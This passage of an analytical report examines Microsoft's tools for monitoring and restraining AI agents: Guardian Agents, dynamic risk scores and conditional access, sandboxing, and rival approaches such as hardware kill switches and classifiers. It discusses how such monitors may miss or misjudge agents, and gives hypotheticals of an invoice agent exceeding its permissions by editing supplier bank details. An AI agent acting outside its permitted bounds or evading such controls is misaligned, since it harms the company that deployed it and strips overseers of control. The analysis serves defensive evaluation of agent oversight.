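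Microsoft is uneven in disclosing its own AI systems' reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning writes out its full reasoning before its answer. Project Perception also shows users its agents' reasoning, as UNU noted, and Microsoft describes the system's decisions as "scoped, traceable, and replayable". But Microsoft doesn't appear to have said whether those users see a model's full chain of thought or a summary, or what reasoning is visible from its security model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. A replay of an agent's steps would show what it did, and Gallot considers that kind of record insufficient.

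According to its documentation, Microsoft has offered customers summaries of the reasoning of the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. It has also warned them that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may break the terms of use and lead to suspension. Microsoft may have had little choice, since the models are OpenAI's. Even so, customers couldn't get what Nadella calls non-negotiable from Microsoft.

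In November, Microsoft announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations. It begins with expanded participation in agent standards work at NIST, the US standards agency, and includes tools to preserve evidence when a company changes models, according to AiSeek's *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026). The article lists Accenture, Mastercard and Volvo Cars among the participants. Customers like these can agree on what they want to see, but they depend on the developers of the leading models to provide the reasoning.

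Some useful records don't depend on raw reasoning. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues argue that methods for explaining a single prediction work poorly for agents, and they list an agent's goals, plans, memory and tool use among the things to make visible. An invoice agent could file a short plan before it starts, saying it will match 200 invoices and edit no supplier records. Fixed software could then stop the agent the first time it tried to edit one of those records. The plan might not reflect the agent's real reasons, but the company could still enforce it by checking the agent's actions.

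## Availability, rival products and Microsoft's commercial interest

On October 19, customers could use only part of what Microsoft announced. Discovery of local agents worked on Windows and was in preview on macOS, and the Microsoft Execution Container had already been released. Microsoft's posts gave no release dates for the new risk controls or the Guardian Agents. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the risk controls were in private preview, which normally means only invited customers can try them, and that Microsoft planned to offer them more widely at its Ignite conference in November.

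### What changed by early December

Microsoft's regular monthly update, *What's new in Microsoft Security* (Rayani, 2026), presented the November changes as improvements to agent security and least privilege, among other things. The larger changes came twelve days later at Ignite.

Dynamic Agent Risk moved from private preview to preview on November 17. Microsoft describes it as a single view of each agent's risk that appears in Defender, Entra, Purview and the Microsoft 365 admin center. That suggests the security and identity teams will see the same risk level for an invoice agent, which was unclear in October. Dynamic Permissions was also in preview by then.

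Project Perception became generally available as Microsoft Perception, but with only some of its agents. Kovacs listed four blue team agents and the Recon Agent as available, with integrations still in preview. The Guardian Agents were not on that list, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a general release for them. A customer who read only that Perception was "now generally available" could easily assume that the Guardian Agents were included.

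Reports had also disagreed about whether the summer preview was public, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) described it, or private. Foley's *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play* (2026) offers a likely explanation: the preview was worldwide, but only for business customers already testing MDASH.

| Feature | October 19 | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of local agents | Available on Windows, preview on macOS | Available on Windows, with growth from 60 to 65 types planned |
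| Dynamic Agent Risk | Private preview | Preview |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Private preview | No general release announced |
| Dynamic Permissions | Private preview | Preview |
| Guardian Agents and their playbooks | Announced without a date | No general release announced |
| Microsoft Execution Container | Generally available | Generally available |
| Insight into agents' reasoning | Proposed without a date | Still no date |

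Defender's runtime protection for local agents, which works without the risk score, also became generally available on Windows. Microsoft lists Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's command-line version and OpenClaw among the supported agents. Administrators can also restrict unapproved agents on Windows computers, as ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) noted in a summary of a Dark Reading report.

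A company that wanted protection in early December could therefore use finished products to find its agents, sandbox some of them and block some attacks. It had to rely on previews for gradual restrictions based on risk, and Microsoft generally offers previews without its usual service guarantees. Some older risk-based controls could fill part of the gap. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) had described risk-based Conditional Access policies for agents in March, so the main addition in October was the range of responses between allowing an agent and blocking it.

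### What the controls cost

Microsoft 365 E7 costs $99 per user per month. According to Microsoft, it includes Agent 365, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the Entra Suite and Microsoft 365 E5, an older package of office and security software. A company can also buy Agent 365 separately. *Microsoft Security Products for AI* (2026), an independent guide from the spring, lists its price as $15 per user per month, regardless of the number of agents.

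In October, Digital Matters reported that the new risk controls would require either E7, or Agent 365 combined with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. For a company licensing 1,000 employees, E7 would cost $1,188,000 a year and Agent 365 $180,000. The Agent 365 figure excludes Defender, so the two are comparable only if the company already has Defender. Small organisations can see a basic inventory of their agents without paying extra, because Microsoft includes the Agent 365 registry in its Business plans.

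By contrast, Microsoft charges for Perception by consumption, with pay-as-you-go as one option. If it prices Guardian Agents the same way, customers will pay for every investigation, including those of harmless agents. The company in the earlier example, where only 9% of alerts were real, would pay for about 11 investigations for each real problem. Microsoft would earn more from a score that raised more false alarms, at least until customers complained or turned the feature off. Customers therefore have good reason to ask for the false positive rate before agreeing to a budget.

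### Where the term "guardian agent" comes from

Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, was using the term "guardian agents" well before Microsoft's launch. In a June 2025 forecast, it described them as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and gave them three roles. Reviewers check the content an AI produces, monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up, and protectors adjust or block agents' actions and permissions while they work.

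Microsoft's Guardian Agents are monitors and protectors, but they don't seem to be reviewers in Gartner's sense, because Microsoft hasn't described them as checking ordinary work, such as whether an agent matched each of 200 invoices correctly. Microsoft gives part of the protector's job to Dynamic Conditional Access, which applies an administrator's policy and doesn't need an AI model to make the final decision. A product that follows Gartner's definition could leave that decision to AI, so buyers may want to ask which parts of any guardian product follow fixed rules.

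Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up 10–15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Forecasts of young markets are often wrong, but this one helps explain why so many companies want to sell guardian agents.

In November, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026) publicised Gartner's favourable rating of Agent 365. The rating was for AI agent management platforms, a different category. Magic Quadrant reports compare suppliers on ability to execute and completeness of vision, and don't measure how many misbehaving agents a product catches. The rating came out two weeks before Dynamic Agent Risk left private preview, so it is probably weak evidence about the October features.

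### How rivals approach the problem

Google had a product much like the original Project Perception before Microsoft did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* compared Perception to Google's AI Threat Defense, which came out in May 2026 and uses red, blue and green agents from Wiz, a cloud security company Google bought. The comparison is about defence against attackers and doesn't show that Google supervises a company's own agents as Microsoft does.

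Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, has put more emphasis on physical control. Its Open Agent Safety Platform calls for isolating agents and for kill switches in hardware, according to ClawBeat's *Microsoft says AI agents are like insider threats* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article. A hardware switch should be harder for an agent to disable than one in software the agent can reach. But if an invoice agent changes one supplier's bank details, switching off the machine can't block that change while letting the other invoices go through. A person or other software also has to notice the problem and decide to use the switch.

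Pillar Security is an independent vendor, meaning it doesn't sell a leading model or a large cloud service. In July, three months before Microsoft's launch, Sarig described an approach for Pillar that closely resembles Microsoft's. It involves keeping a complete list of agents, learning their normal behaviour, and stopping harmful actions before they happen. Microsoft's version has a practical advantage for companies that already use Entra and Defender, because those products control sign-in and collect telemetry. An independent vendor has to connect to such systems from outside.

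The companies that make agents also build controls into them. Claude Code's auto mode, whose error rates Anthropic published in March, is an example.

| Product or approach | Where the control sits | Agents it covers | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's October tools | In the sign-in system, the computer and the network | Microsoft's and many other companies' | Fixed policies that use a risk score, plus AI in the Guardian Agents |
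| Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform | In an isolated environment and in hardware | Unclear | Isolation is a fixed rule; what triggers the kill switch is unclear |
| Pillar's approach | Between an agent's decision and its action | Every agent in a company, as a goal | Comparison with normal behaviour |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Inside the agent's own software | Claude Code | An AI classifier |

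The option in the last row is the furthest from what Nadella recommends, because one company supplies the agent, the model and the check. It is also the only one of the four with published error rates for the kind of decision a guardian has to make. A customer has to weigh the independence of the check against the evidence that it works, and could choose much better if the other suppliers published comparable figures.

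### Who gains if customers distrust models

Microsoft can earn money in several ways when a company uses an invoice agent. It sells tools for building the agent, a cloud service to run it and access to OpenAI's models. It now also sells the agent's identity, risk score and supervision. Windows Central played on this conflict in its headline, and ITPro had noted before the launch that Microsoft is itself an AI provider. The overlap is especially clear in the E7 package, because a company that buys it to control its agents also gets Copilot, another AI product to supervise.

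Nadella's advice could also help Microsoft indirectly, by encouraging customers to see models as interchangeable. Suppose a company will pay $100 a month for a working invoice agent, including the model and the software around it. If only one supplier has a good enough model, it might charge $80, leaving at most $20 for everyone else. If the company thinks three suppliers' models are equally good, competition might bring the model's price down to $40. Suppliers of the sign-in system, cloud service and security tools, all of which Microsoft sells, can then compete for the remaining $60.

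The company would also find it harder to leave Microsoft than to change models. Changing models may mean changing a setting and rerunning some tests, while replacing Entra would mean moving every employee's account, every agent's identity and years of access policies. A customer that follows Nadella's advice to keep authority separate from the model therefore puts more of its system into the part that is hardest to replace.

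But Microsoft's interest is mixed. It has invested heavily in OpenAI, develops its own models and resells other companies' models, so falling model prices would hurt some of its businesses. It would also lose if its warnings persuaded customers to stop using agents. Microsoft probably benefits most from customers who distrust models enough to buy controls but keep adding agents. Agent 365 caters to those customers. At Ignite, alongside the risk controls, Microsoft introduced analytics that show managers where AI is paying off and help them forecast spending.

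Microsoft's commercial interest may have influenced what it chose to disclose, though that interest doesn't make its argument wrong. Gallot and Nadella ask model developers for more openness, but Microsoft hasn't published the error rates of its own risk score, which it could do without anyone else's cooperation.

### Replies to the criticism

A security argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Anderson argued for outside controls in 1972 on behalf of the US Air Force, which bought computers and had nothing to gain from selling such controls.

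OpenAI gives similar advice, although it sells the models that Microsoft tells customers to distrust. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published two months before the launch, explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI has its own reason to say this, since companies that feel safe will buy more agents. But the two companies' interests partly conflict, so their agreement that agents need limits makes it less likely that Microsoft invented the need in order to sell a product.

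This reply is a better argument for the principle than for buying the products. A company could use the settings in its accounting system to stop its invoice agent from changing bank details, perhaps at no extra cost. Whether it should also pay for a risk score and Guardian Agents depends on how well they work.

Microsoft can also point out that its tools cover its own agents as well as its rivals'. Defender lists both, and Gallot did not exempt Microsoft's models from the warning. Microsoft is extending Entra Agent ID to agents on 11 outside platforms, including those of OpenAI, Salesforce and SAP, and expects to finish in December. For some of these agents, administrators will be able to see what someone asked the agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded.

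This benefits a company that would otherwise have to check a separate console for each platform. The conflict of interest remains, though, because covering rivals' agents also makes customers more dependent on Entra. Coverage may also be uneven, since Microsoft warns that capabilities vary by platform and is likely to have the fullest records for agents on its own platforms. An agent built elsewhere might go unnoticed because Microsoft receives less information about it, or look riskier because information showing that it is safe is missing.

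There is no evidence that the risk score favours Microsoft's agents, but customers can't check the formula. They could test it by giving the same forbidden task to a Copilot agent and a Claude agent many times. If the score rose in 18 of 20 tests with Claude and 14 of 20 with Copilot, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. An outside laboratory could run hundreds of tests and publish the results.

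### Whether Microsoft's controls are independent

Whether Microsoft's tools keep authority separate from the supply of intelligence, as Nadella asks, depends on what else the customer buys from Microsoft.

A company that runs Claude on Amazon's cloud and sets its permissions in Microsoft's Entra comes close to keeping its controls independent of the companies that supply and run the model. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon controls Entra, so if Anthropic released a faulty new version of Claude, the limits set there would stay the same.

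A company that builds its invoice agent in Copilot Studio, runs it on Azure and supervises it with Perception has much less separation. It still keeps authority in the sense that it writes its own policies, and the model and the controls could come from different developers, since OpenAI may have trained the model. But Microsoft runs the software that carries out the policies, stores the logs and investigates incidents, so one fault or break-in at Microsoft could affect both the agent and all the controls meant to restrain it.

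In a similar case involving ordinary accounts, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to forge sign-in credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The State Department noticed the intrusion partly because it had paid for more detailed logs than many customers had. Microsoft later made more of those logs available at no extra charge.

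That case did not involve AI agents, but it is relevant for two reasons. The forged credentials got around the customers' own access rules because Microsoft ran the system that checked credentials. What a customer could find out about a failure at Microsoft also depended on which Microsoft licence it had bought. A company relying on Agent 365 should therefore ask which logs it would lose if it moved to a cheaper plan.

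Of Nadella's principles, independent auditability is the hardest to meet with a single supplier. If a Guardian Agent wrongly cleared the invoice agent, an auditor using only Defender's records would be relying on Microsoft's own evidence to judge its supervision. The auditor would also need records from outside Microsoft, such as bank statements.

A company can depend less on Microsoft without replacing it. It can copy its logs every day to another supplier's storage, and ask its bank to hold any payment to a new account until an employee confirms it by phone. The bank's check would still work if Entra, Perception and the agent all failed at once. Running a second security system for every agent would cost far more and might produce conflicting orders, so it probably makes sense only for agents that could do very serious damage.
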